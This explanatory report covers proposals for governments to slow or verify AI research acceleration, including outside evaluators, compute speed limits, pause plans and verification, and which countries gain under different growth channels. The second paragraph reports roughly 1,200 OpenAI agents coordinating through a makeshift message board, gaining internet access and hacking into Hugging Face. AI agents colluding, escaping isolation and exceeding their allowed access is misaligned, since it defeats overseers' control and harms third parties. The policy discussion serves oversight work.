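Chan and colleagues want governments to go beyond reporting. They suggest that outside evaluators could test AI systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies. They compare this with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which supervises nuclear power plants. Governments could also allow further automation only if monitoring is adequate, or limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period.

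The same paper proposes drawing up plans with data-centre operators for pausing particular research workloads, and running some tests on isolated networks. It cites an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately, coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access and hacked into Hugging Face.

A speed limit is easiest to enforce on hardware, because a regulator could license a certain number of new chips each year. For software, the regulator would have to measure capability, and the tests might miss important abilities. If both channels are active, limiting only chips would give companies more reason to work on software.

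So far, companies have restrained their own research more than governments have. But pausing one project can free its chips for others, as happened when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026. To slow research as a whole, a pause would have to cover a company's total research compute, or at least every model capable of doing the work.

According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold at AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, which suggests the company may be close to that threshold. But METR used a later baseline, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A public rule would need a fixed baseline and an outside party to decide when the company had crossed the threshold.

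Chan and colleagues acknowledge that limits could delay benefits such as medical cures. Governments could also abuse the limits, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one. Similar concerns apply to a more drastic idea that Sastry and colleagues discuss, in which chips would start a large training run only after several parties approved it. This would prevent anyone from starting a dangerous run alone, but it would also give every party with a veto great power over AI development.

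Companies and countries that fear losing a race may not slow down unless they can check that their rivals are slowing down too. Chan and colleagues therefore propose working out in advance how to verify agreements. Verification is much easier for hardware, since an inspector can count chips but can't establish that nobody has found a better algorithm.

How soon governments should impose limits depends partly on whether software progress will soon be held back by a shortage of chips. If it will, governments will have some warning and can avoid the drawbacks of early limits. Otherwise, they may have only months to respond. Chan and colleagues argue that because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking, governments should prepare their powers now and activate them as evidence arrives. This argument supports building the capacity to slow research more than it supports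 slowing research today.

### Who gains under each channel

Davidson and colleagues argue that a software-driven explosion would most likely begin in the United States and concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If progress also needed better chip technology, power would spread more widely, to countries in the supply chain such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. They say an explosion that needed many new factories could favour countries with a strong industrial base and permissive regulation, such as China and the Gulf states.

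Followers benefit if software spreads quickly and they have enough chips to use it. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. If progress became ten times as fast and the delay stayed the same, those four months would equal more than three years of progress at the old pace. A leader could widen the gap further by keeping its best systems for internal research. If compute is the bottleneck, followers with few chips would also gain less from any software they copied.

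Countries that control essential parts of the chip supply chain have the most power to slow a hardware-driven acceleration, because they can refuse to sell. They could lose some of that power if the acceleration succeeds, because robots that made chip factories quick and cheap to build would let more countries make their own chips instead of depending on a few firms.
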